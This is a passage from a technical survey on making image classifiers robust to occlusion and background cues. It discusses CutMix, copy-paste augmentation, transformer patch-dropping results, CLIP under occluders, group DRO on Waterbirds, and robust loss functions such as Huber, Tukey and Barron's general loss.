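The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives 70% to "dog" and 30% to "cat". If the network gives them 90% and 10%, the loss rises to 0.76. The network therefore has to recognise both animals from partial views.

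CutMix sets the label by each image's share of the pixels, not by how much of each object is visible. If the pasted square contains only the lawn behind the cat, the label is still 0.3 "cat", and if it covers the whole dog, the label is still 0.7 "dog". Mixing the labels helped all the same. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues measured an error of 14.47% with CutMix, 15.89% when they pasted the squares but gave the whole label to the image with the larger share, and 16.45% without CutMix.

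Copy-paste avoids this mismatch. It is used to train models for instance segmentation, which outline each object separately. The program cuts objects out of one photograph along their known outlines and pastes them onto another. It then updates the label by adding the pasted objects, removing newly covered pixels from the outlines of the objects underneath, and deleting any object that is completely hidden. The network can learn where a visible object ends and an occluder begins. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) reports significant improvements on two standard collections, COCO and LVIS, with no extra computation when the trained model is used. These gains are in overall accuracy, so they do not show how much came from better handling of occlusion.

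### What training on occluded images gains

Yun and colleagues tested occlusion by blanking either a central square of each ImageNet photograph or everything outside it. Cutout and CutMix both made ResNet-50 much more robust, while Mixup, which blends two whole images, helped only a little. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout even though its training images contained no blank regions. It also reduced the error on unoccluded images from 23.68% to 21.40%, while Cutout reduced it to 22.93%. With the real occluders in IRUO, however, Mixup and CutMix had small and mixed effects.

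In *D-Feat Occlusions*, Mallick, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of augmentation on Swin and ConvNeXt. They fine-tuned both networks on photographs in which annotators had outlined the parts of each object. For three of the methods, they covered the half of the parts with the largest combined area, using black, content from another photograph, or new content from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Another method gave the classifier some of the generator's internal features alongside its own, both in training and in use.

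The table gives accuracy on about 8,000 ImageNet photographs with random black squares covering 0%, 60% or 80% of the image, and on a separate set of 300 photographs with real occluders.

| Augmentation | ConvNeXt 0% | ConvNeXt 60% | ConvNeXt 80% | ConvNeXt real | Swin 0% | Swin 60% | Swin 80% | Swin real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 78.9% | 57.3% | 82.0% | 88.7% | 83.9% | 71.9% | 77.0% |
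| Black parts | 88.0% | 79.5% | 59.3% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 72.8% | 88.3% |
| Parts from another photograph | 88.2% | 77.5% | 62.9% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 82.9% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| CutMix | 88.1% | 80.9% | 67.4% | 85.4% | 88.8% | 85.1% | 77.2% | 87.0% |
| Generated parts | 88.0% | 81.0% | 69.8% | 87.1% | 89.0% | 84.9% | 78.0% | 89.2% |
| Generator's features | 89.0% | 82.8% | 70.2% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 85.1% | 78.1% | 88.1% |

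Every method improved accuracy with real occluders, by 3 to 8 points for ConvNeXt and 9 to 12 points for Swin. Mallick and colleagues conclude that the two generator-based methods are the best. But with 300 photographs, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. For Swin, the results with generated parts and plain black ones differ by less than 1 point, or about three photographs. An engineer with outlined parts could reasonably start with the black ones, which need no image generator.

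### Why transformers may tolerate missing patches

Self-attention can give missing patches little weight. Suppose half of an image's patches are black, and a query's scaled dot product with the key is 3 for each visible patch and 0 for each black one. Each visible patch then gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times the weight of a black one, and the black patches together get about 5% of the total weight. A convolution can't adjust its weights this way because its filters are the same for every image. Black pixels enter the sum like any others, and the borders of the black squares can look like edges of the object. A transformer still has to learn to give black patches low scores, so the outcome also depends on its training.

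In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) measured this tolerance on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide, and set some patches to zero. They chose these patches at random or used another network's attention to select the most or least important regions. With half the patches removed at random, DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, classified only 0.1% correctly. With 90% removed, the larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly.

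In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black image 224 pixels wide. The whole object was still in view, but ResNet-50's accuracy was 5.4%, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S. Large black areas apparently disrupted ResNet-50 even when they covered nothing, which suggests that missing information was only part of its problem.

These results do not isolate the effect of self-attention. DeiT was trained with extensive augmentation, while Naseer and colleagues list ResNet-50 among the networks trained without it. *MixPro* (2023) shows that training matters by itself, since changing how the training images were mixed raised DeiT-S's accuracy at every level of patch dropping. Newer convolutional networks also tolerate occlusion far better. In Mallick and colleagues' test, ConvNeXt kept 78.9% accuracy with 60% of the image black and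 no augmentation added in fine-tuning, though its standard pre-training includes Random Erasing and CutMix, which may have helped. The test was also easier because it used 158 classes instead of 1,000, but ConvNeXt did so much better than ResNet-50, which scored 0.1%, that convolution alone cannot explain ResNet-50's collapse. Swin still beat ConvNeXt by about 15 points with 80% of the image black, again with no augmentation added in fine-tuning.

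### How far blank squares resemble real occlusion

Randomly dropped patches rarely hide a whole part of an object. If a dog's head fills nine patches and each has a 50% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing the entire head is $0.5^9$, or about 0.2%, whereas a sofa can easily hide all of it. Naseer and colleagues found that the gap between transformers and convolutional networks narrowed when they removed squares about 56 pixels wide. They suggest that removing such large squares often leaves too little evidence for any network. Shifting the squares off the transformers' grid, or dropping single pixels, did not change the general pattern, although one large transformer, ViT-L, lost much of its accuracy with the shifted grid.

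Blank squares also have no texture. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) used irregular shapes filled with flat grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble to cover parts of photographs of 196 car models. A transformer fine-tuned on unoccluded cars lost more accuracy with the textured fillings than with grey, and more with vegetation or rubble than with smoke. The fillings hid the same share of the image, so the extra loss must come from the texture. Attention maps support this explanation, since the network's attention stayed on the visible parts of the car with grey but often shifted to the occluder with vegetation or rubble. Patch dropping therefore measures tolerance to missing evidence but gives little information about tolerance to misleading evidence.

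### Transformers and convolutional networks in CLIP

CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions, provides a fairer comparison of architectures. These models can classify an image by comparing it with written class names, without further training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested nine variants on 18 types of vehicle, with about 50 photographs of each type, around 30 of them for testing. Grey occluders covered from 0% to 100% of the image in steps of 5 percentage points. Thin streaks imitated rain, and dots 1 to 3 pixels wide imitated snow. The coarser occluders were a blank area sliding in from the left, six vertical bars, and randomly chosen cells of a 10 × 10 grid.

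Their robustness score, NAUC, is the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, divided by the accuracy without occlusion:

$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{A_i + A_{i+1}}{2}$$

Here $A_i$ is the accuracy at level $i$ and $n = 20$ is the number of steps.

A convolutional CLIP model and the transformer ViT-B/16 are similar in size and had the same unoccluded accuracy, 34.8%, so dividing their occluded accuracy by it does not distort the comparison. The transformer scored 60.0% with snow and 54.7% with rain, while the convolutional model scored 38.2% and 32.6%. For the sliding area, the scores were almost the same, at 74.8% and 72.2%. The transformer's advantage depended heavily on the occluder. Even without occlusion, both models are too inaccurate for most uses.

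Fine occluders were harder for transformers too. PE-Core-ViT-L, a stronger transformer, averaged 61.3% accuracy with rain and snow and 78.9% with the three coarser occluders. When 80% of the image was covered, its accuracy fell by 60.2 points with rain and 21.6 points with bars. Swin showed the same weakness to diffuse occluders in Kassaw and colleagues' tests, so models with very different training share it.

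Van Woerden and colleagues also adapted one transformer, CLIPA-ViT-L/14, to the 18 vehicle types with 16 training photographs per type. They tried both linear probing, which trains only a final classification layer on top of the frozen network, and full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters. The last two columns below show the average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, calculated from the published scores by multiplying NAUC by the unoccluded accuracy.

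| Training | Accuracy without occlusion | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow | Average accuracy, all five occluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 36.2% |
| Linear probing | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 48.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% | 58.7% |

Linear probing and full fine-tuning both lowered NAUC under snow, but much of the drop comes from dividing by a higher unoccluded accuracy. Average accuracy under snow was unchanged by linear probing and rose by more than 11 points with full fine-tuning. At some levels of snow, linear probing was less accurate than the zero-shot model (43.1% compared with 49.1% when snow covered 30% of the image), while full fine-tuning was at least as accurate at every level. This is probably because linear probing trains only a new final layer, which can only reweight existing features, and those weights were fitted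 to clear photographs. Van Woerden and colleagues recommend adding realistic occluders during training, though they did not test this.

### Filling in the hidden part before recognition

Inpainting replaces marked pixels with plausible content, usually produced by an image generator. Amodal completion predicts an object's full shape, including the hidden part, and often its appearance too. A typical system outlines the visible part, works out which neighbouring objects are in front, predicts the full outline and then fills in the missing region inside it. A robot needs the full shape to grasp a half-hidden mug, but a classifier needs it only if it makes its labels more accurate.

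Filling in cannot add evidence about the particular object. If $X$ is the visible part of the image, $Y$ the correct class and $Z$ a completed image that a program computes from $X$, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. The best attainable accuracy therefore cannot rise. An individual classifier may still do better, because the completed image looks more like its training images and because the generator has learned things about objects that the classifier has not. The danger is that a wrong guess looks as real as the rest of the photograph.

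In the 2023 thesis *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu varied how much of the image was covered and the scale of the pattern, from large chunks to fine pepper noise. Inpainting before classification helped significantly with medium and fine patterns, but with large chunks it misled both models and people. This makes sense because the visible pixels around a small hole limit what could plausibly fill it, while those around a large hole leave many more possibilities. Medium patterns were the hardest for both pretrained models and people. But Naseer and colleagues found that accuracy was lower with single pixels missing than with whole patches missing, so the worst scale may depend on the models and patterns tested.

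Large gaps also create a circular problem, since an object is much easier to complete if you already know what it is. Mallick and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the correct class name in its prompt, which is possible with labelled training images but not with new ones. They used the generated parts only for training, and gave the finished classifier the occluded photographs unaltered. Multimodal models may not reliably supply the missing name, since those Liu and colleagues tested did much worse as more of the object was hidden.

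Gijzen and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the occluder's texture without guessing what was behind it. Their method, OASIC, stores features from one unoccluded photograph of each car model. It compares every part of a new image with these features, treats unfamiliar parts as occluders and paints them grey. It then estimates how much of the image is occluded and selects one of several classifiers, each fine-tuned on grey occluders up to a different maximum size. Averaged over levels of occlusion, accuracy was 23.7 points higher than for a model fine-tuned on unoccluded cars and 18.5 points higher than for one fine-tuned on cars behind vegetation.

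OASIC depends on finding the occluder, which becomes harder as less of the car is visible. Gijzen and colleagues measured how often a random occluder pixel scored as more unusual than a random unoccluded one; guessing would give 50%. For rubble, the rate was 94.4% when a fifth of the image was occluded and 58.4% when four fifths was. The occluders were synthetic, and the only objects were cars. In a scene with many kinds of object, an unfamiliar one might look like an occluder.

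### Signs that the training has gone wrong

If accuracy improves only with the type of occluder used in training, the network may have learned to ignore grey rectangles, for example, without getting any better at recognising a car behind a hedge. Lu found that fine-tuning on occluded images raised accuracy considerably, but suspected that the models had come to rely on a different set of features. A network can also become too specialised to the amount of occlusion it was trained on. Gijzen and colleagues' classifiers did best when the test images were about as occluded as the most heavily covered training images, and accuracy declined gradually away from that level.

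Engineers can check for this by keeping one type of occluder, such as branches, out of training and comparing the gain on that type with the gain on familiar ones. The test should include real photographs of the held-out type where possible, because a synthetic test can also miss a useful gain. In Mallick and colleagues' experiment, training on images with parts filled in from another photograph lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 1.5 points when black squares covered 60% of the image, but raised it by about 6 points with real occluders. Even a gain on every type of accidental occluder would not show that the model can withstand occluders chosen to make it fail.

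Lower accuracy on unoccluded images is another warning sign. In DeVries and Taylor's tests, this accuracy rose with the size of the Cutout square up to a point, then fell below that of a network trained without Cutout. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how common occlusion is. If 10% of images are occluded, a method that gains 5 points on those and loses 1 point on the rest changes overall accuracy by $0.1 \times 5 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.4$ points. It may still be worth using if errors on occluded objects are much more serious, as with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

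## Reducing dependence on the background

Covering part of each training image makes a network use more of the object but does not stop it from using the background. If a black square covers a dog's head, the lawn around the dog still helps the network predict the label.

Backgrounds cause errors in two ways. First, a model may use the background as a cue for the class. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, which a model might mistake for a snow leopard because of the snow. Second, another object may disturb the model's response to the target, even if the two are not usually seen together. When Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room, a detector missed a cup that it had found before.

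### Why ordinary training rewards background cues

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images, so it favours any cue that gives the right answer for most of them. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that misclassified all 56 and got everything else right would still have 98.8% accuracy on the training set.

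In one run, with a strong penalty on large weights, ResNet-50 classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 20 of the 56 that showed waterbirds on land. With the usual weak penalty it classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background, probably because it had memorised the rare examples without learning to ignore the background.

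Models trained on captions can still rely on the background. *SAGE* (2025) points out that a caption such as "a photo of a landbird" leaves out the land, so a CLIP model can learn to match the caption to the scenery. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% of the same birds on land.

### Swapping the background

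To measure the use of background cues, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out each object and pasted it onto two kinds of background. One came from another image of the same class, and the other from an image of a randomly chosen class. The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

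$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

Both test sets contain pasted objects with rough edges, so subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels most of the effect of the editing. The gap was 14.3 points (89.9% − 75.6%) for a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes and 6.0 points (82.3% − 76.3%) for one trained on all of ImageNet.

The two networks scored 96.3% and 96.2% on unedited photographs, and each lost about 20 points on random backgrounds, so this comparison alone would have made them seem equally dependent on the background. But the second network lost nearly 14 of those points even when the new background came from the right class. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain its smaller gap between right-class and random backgrounds by its larger number of classes or training images.

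They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class. Accuracy with the worst available background was therefore at most 12.5%, far below the average with random backgrounds. A single insect background could make the classifier label up to 52% of the other objects as "insect". All these backgrounds came from ordinary photographs, with no optimisation of their pixels.

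### Inserting another object

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the other kind of error by moving a pasted object across a photograph in small steps and running a detector at each position. They matched the detector's boxes before and after the insertion, ignoring the new object's box. They then averaged the overlap between matched boxes of the same class, counting missing boxes as zero, and classed a position as affected if the average fell below a threshold.

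With a threshold of 0.5, the inserted object affected 20.6% of positions, averaged over 29 photographs. Some of this was simple occlusion. Among positions where the new object overlapped none of the original boxes, the figure was 4.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased that figure to 22.4%, so small shifts in distant boxes were much more common than lost objects.

Detectors depend on the background partly because they process an object using a rectangular box around it and features whose receptive fields extend beyond that box. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this with a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the box did not correct the label, but also blanking the non-cat pixels inside it changed the label to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

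Another possible cause is the step in which a detector discards boxes that overlap a more confident one. If the inserted object suppresses one box, the detector may keep a neighbouring box it would otherwise have discarded, and the change can spread across the image.

The pasted objects had abrupt edges, and this experiment had no control for them comparable to the same-class backgrounds. Unfamiliar combinations such as elephants and sofas do not fully explain the results, because copying an object to another place in its own photograph also changed detections.

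### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and varied how closely the object's class was related to the class the background came from. They measured relatedness by comparing the two classes' weights in ten trained classifiers. In all 35 models they tested, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, accuracy fell as the classes became less related. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairs than for the most related. The drop persisted when they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges.

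The pattern depends on how relatedness is measured, since distances based on a dictionary or on CLIP's text features gave different curves. Some backgrounds, more often human environments than nature scenes, even became less harmful as the classes grew further apart.

Bersch and colleagues also found that the transformer ViT-B/16 sometimes chose the wrong class even though many image patches supported the right one. A rule that sometimes switched to the runner-up class, based partly on how tightly its supporting patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. They measured the gain on the images they had used to choose the rule, so it may be smaller on new ones. In most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds, however, no patch gave much support for the object.

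Accuracy can drop on images with unusual backgrounds for reasons other than the background. CounterAnimal, a common test for CLIP, contains images of 45 kinds of animal in typical ("easy") and untypical ("hard") surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the example of polar bears on grass. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. They then masked groups of patches to find the regions behind each answer, and put the proportion of background-driven errors at 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, and the two sets also differed in other ways, such as pose.

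This method probably underestimates the effect of the background, because a little snow or grass can change a close decision between two cats even when the model relies mostly on the animal. Swapping backgrounds behind the same object avoids the problem. When Agarwal and colleagues did this with an image editor for 33 classes, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points depending on the class, so an average can hide a severe weakness in the one class that matters.

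Vision models rely on the background even more to recognize actions than to recognize objects. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames that placed a person doing one action against the background of another. Choosing from 400 actions, CLIP picked the one that matched the background in 15.07% of frames and the one the person was doing in 4.32%.

Multimodal models that answer questions are also easy to distract. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a question about one image along with up to five irrelevant images. Separate images differ from clutter within one scene, but using them made it possible to test whether the models had looked in the wrong place. Five distractors lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while five black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the distractors'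 content.

Naming the right image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points that one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, had lost. Removing the other images after the model had correctly picked the relevant one restored its accuracy completely. Blocking attention from the text to the distractors in the middle layers corrected 47% of the failures and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. The distractors had apparently altered the model's internal representation of the question. Huynh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give the same answer probabilities with and without distractors. This raised its score on a stricter measure by 16 points with five distractors, without reducing accuracy on single images. The stricter measure counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the right option in each position on the list. All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters,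 so the effect sizes may not carry over to the much larger commercial models.

Step-by-step reasoning has not solved the problem. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested ten models and found that reasoning models were consistently less robust than their base models to meaningful but irrelevant additions, though about equally robust to noise and blur. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that visual distractors lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. Objects that conflicted with the target did the most harm, while those that agreed with it did little or none.

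### Training on random backgrounds

The most direct remedy is to paste each training object onto backgrounds from random classes, so that the background no longer predicts the label. Xiao and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50. The first three networks in the table were trained on the same number of images, and the last is the nine-class network from the worked example.

| Training images | Unedited photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Gap |
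|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 |
| Random-class backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |
| Unedited, about four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

Training on random backgrounds eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy on unedited photographs by 12.7 points. Training on same-class backgrounds, which are still informative, lowered it by 10.9 points, so most of the drop did not come from losing the background as a cue. The likely causes are the crude cut-outs and the unnatural look of the pasted images.

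A small gap should not be the only aim. The network in the last row, trained on about four times as many ordinary photographs, still depended on the background, but on every test, including the one with random backgrounds, it was more accurate than the network trained with randomised backgrounds.

Better image editing may reduce the drawbacks of changing backgrounds. *ForAug* (2025) describes a method that cuts out the objects, fills the holes with an inpainting model and discards backgrounds that are at least 80% inpainted. Segmentation takes most of the extra computation, but it only has to run once. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) describes a variant for networks that learn without labels by comparing images. It teaches the network to match one object across two backgrounds and to separate two objects that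 share a background.

### Reweighting rare combinations

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) leaves the images alone and changes what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues divided Waterbirds into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and minimised the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

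Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\hat P_g$ for the training images in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step, it draws an image, multiplies the weight of that image's group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network in proportion to $q_g$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a loss of 2, a group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.29 in one step, so groups with high losses soon dominate training.

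If the network can fit every training image, every group's loss approaches zero and the group weights have little effect. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the network's parameters or early stopping. On Waterbirds, the large penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. Adding an allowance for small groups, on which a network overfits more easily, raised it to 90.5%.

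In a broader comparison, ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on the worst group. Sampling equally from each group gave 95.1% and 88.0%, and group DRO gave 93.5% and 91.4%. Group DRO lost 3.5 points on the usual mix of images, but its expected accuracy stays at about 91% or more for any other mix of the four groups. Equal sampling is simpler and achieved most of the gain on the worst group.

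Both methods require identifying the misleading cue in advance and labeling every training image by group. That is feasible for two backgrounds but much harder for the thousands of settings in a general collection. The rare group may also have too few images to be representative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the rare group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods.

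### Segmenting the object before classifying it

A program can also remove the background when the model is in use. OCCAM, the method Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, uses a segmentation model to outline everything in the image. For each outline, it can then paint everything outside grey, crop to what remains and classify it. It needs no further training, and its accuracy was at or near 100% on several background tests, including Waterbirds.

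Those scores depend on choosing the right outline. One of OCCAM's two selection rules picks the outline that gives the most certain prediction. The other picks the outline that gives the true label the highest probability, but the true label is unknown when the system is in use. This second rule also overstates the classifier's accuracy, because an image with ten outlines gives it ten chances to produce the right answer. Rubinstein and colleagues intended the rule only to separate errors in selection from errors in segmentation, and they regard selection as the unsolved part.

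RCOR, a method by Janouskova and colleagues, classifies both the whole image and crops of possible objects, then chooses between the answers. A detector proposes boxes, each with a score $w$ for how much its contents look like an object of any kind. A classifier labels each crop with confidence $p$, and RCOR selects the crop with the highest $w \times p$. It uses that crop's label if the product exceeds $w_1 \times p_{\text{full}}$, where $w_1$ is the highest box score and $p_{\text{full}}$ is the classifier's confidence on the whole image. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image.

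If the selected crop has the highest box score, RCOR compares the answers for the crop and the whole image and picks the more confident one. In one example, CLIP classified a tight crop of a car as "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole image as "car" with 80%, so RCOR chooses "car". In another, the crop gave "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole image "tennis ball" with 89%, so it chooses "apple". The rule fails when the wrong answer is the more confident one. Across the tests, using crops alone improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds but reduced it on ordinary ones, while combining crops with whole images gave accuracy close to the better of the two. The method needs an extra detector and several classifications per image.

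### When the background is legitimate evidence

Suppose that the object's appearance $o$ depends on its class $c$ but not on the background $b$. Then

$$P(c \mid o, b) \propto P(o \mid c)\, P(c \mid b)$$

In a hypothetical example, nine out of ten birds on a lake are waterbirds. Reeds hide most of one bird, and the visible wing tip favours "landbird" by 1.5 to 1. Together, the lake and the wing tip favour "waterbird" by 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A classifier that ignored the lake and had no other information about which type is more common would choose "landbird". If a clear view favoured "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, the lake would only reduce those odds to about 111 to 1. Context therefore matters most when the object is tiny, blurred or mostly hidden, and a well-calibrated model would give it little influence otherwise.

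Removing the background can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Janouskova and colleagues cite an experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds recognised nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on cropped objects got wrong. Xiao and colleagues estimated that their network needed the background to classify 35% of its test images correctly, while the background caused errors in only 3%. The 35% is probably too high, because they tested each object on a random background, which can cause errors as well as remove useful context.

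The calculation for the lake also assumes that the nine-to-one ratio holds where the system is used. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common on another lake, the water there gives no information about the type of bird, and a model that still relies on it will mislabel many half-hidden landbirds. Engineers can check whether the background helps by comparing accuracy on crops and whole images from the intended location, separately for small, occluded and clearly visible objects.

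## Fitting with outlier-robust losses

A classifier can use the surrounding lake to help identify a half-hidden bird, but a system that measures the bird's distance needs readings from the bird itself. Many measuring systems fit a model to the image by choosing parameters $\theta$, such as the pose of a stop sign, that bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the measurements. The residual at measurement $i$ is $r_i = y_i - f_i(\theta)$, where $y_i$ is the measured value and $f_i(\theta)$ is the predicted one. If a branch covers part of the sign, the pixels on the branch have large residuals even at the correct pose. These pixels are outliers, measurements that the fitted model does not account for.

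Suppose a depth camera takes five readings of the distance to a sign, in metres: 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5. The last reading hit a branch in front of the sign. The mean is 1.7, which matches the distance to neither the sign nor the branch, while the median is 2.0. The mean minimises the sum of squared residuals, and the median minimises the sum of absolute residuals. The choice of loss therefore determines how far one bad reading can move the estimate.

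The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of outliers that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. One reading is enough to break the mean. If the 0.5 became 1,000, the mean would be 201.6 and the median would still be 2.0. The median breaks down only when about half the readings are outliers. If three of the five fall on the branch (2.0, 2.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5), the median is 0.5. No rule that uses only these numbers can reliably do better, because a sign at 0.5 metres would produce the same five values if two readings missed it and hit a wall behind it.

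### Six losses and their response to a large error

A robust loss $\rho(r)$ limits the effect of large residuals, and the fit minimises $\sum_i \rho(r_i)$. The influence $\psi(r) = \rho'(r)$ measures how strongly a residual affects the fit. The weight $w(r) = \psi(r)/r$ is the ratio of this influence to the influence under the squared loss $r^2/2$. The scale $c$ sets the size at which we start to suspect that a residual is an outlier. In the table, "up to $c$" means $|r| \le c$, and all the losses are close to $r^2/2$ for small residuals.

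| Loss | $\rho(r)$ | Weight $w(r)$ | Influence as the error grows | Weight at $r = 3c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $r^2/2$ | $1$ | Grows without limit | 1 |
| Huber | $r^2/2$ up to $c$, then $c\lvert r\rvert - c^2/2$ | $1$ up to $c$, then $c/\lvert r\rvert$ | Levels off at $c$ | 0.33 |
| Cauchy | $c^2 \ln\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{2c^2}\right)$ | $\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{2c^2}\right)^{-1}$ | Rises, then falls slowly towards 0 | 0.18 |
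| Geman-McClure | $\frac{2c^2r^2}{r^2+4c^2}$ | $\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{4c^2}\right)^{-2}$ | Rises, then falls faster towards 0 | 0.09 |
| Tukey | $\frac{c^2}{6}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{r^2}{c^2}\right)^3\right]$ up to $c$, then $\frac{c^2}{6}$ | $\left(1-\frac{r^2}{c^2}\right)^2$ up to $c$, then $0$ | Rises, then falls to 0 at $c$ | 0 |
| Truncated | $r^2/2$ up to $c$, then $c^2/2$ | $1$ up to $c$, then $0$ | Rises, then drops to 0 at $c$ | 0 |

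Under the Huber loss, a distant outlier still influences the fit, but no more than one just beyond $c$. The last four losses are redescending, which means that the influence of an error falls again once the error is large enough, so an occluder can have almost no effect on the fit.

The scale has to match the ordinary noise in the readings, but outliers can distort the estimate of that noise too. The standard deviation of the first five readings is 0.67 metres, mostly because of the branch. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median, is less sensitive to outliers and is only 0.1 metres here. *Robust Optimization for Deep Regression* (Belagiannis, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2015) multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed errors. It uses the result as the unit of scale and sets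 Tukey's $c$ to 4.6851 units. The branch then lies about 10 units from the median and gets no weight. If the unit were the ordinary standard deviation, the branch would lie only 2.2 units away and keep 60% of its weight.

### Barron's general loss

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, linked several of these losses with one formula:

$$\rho(r,\alpha,c) = \frac{|\alpha-2|}{\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{(r/c)^2}{|\alpha-2|}+1\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right]$$

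The shape parameter $\alpha$ controls the robustness. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = 0$ the formula is undefined, but its limits are the squared loss and the Cauchy loss, respectively. At $\alpha = 1$ it gives a smooth version of the Huber loss, and at $\alpha = -2$ it gives Geman-McClure. As $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity, it approaches the Welsch loss, $1 - \exp(-r^2/2c^2)$, under which errors larger than $3c$ have almost no influence on the fit. These forms differ from those in the table only by the constant factor $c^2$. The Tukey and truncated losses do not belong to the family.

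Barron also describes the family as a range of averages. With $\alpha = 2$ the fit finds a mean, with $\alpha = 1$ something like a median, and with very negative $\alpha$ a local mode, meaning a value around which readings cluster. If three of five readings lie on the branch, the largest cluster is there too, so making the loss more robust doesn't help.

An engineer can set $\alpha$ by hand or optimise it along with the other parameters. Minimising the loss directly over $\alpha$ would push $\alpha$ as low as possible, because lowering it never increases the loss. Barron therefore turned the loss into a probability distribution. Lowering $\alpha$ makes large errors more probable under this distribution but small ones less probable, so optimising $\alpha$ involves a trade-off between the two.

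### Reweighting, and why the start matters

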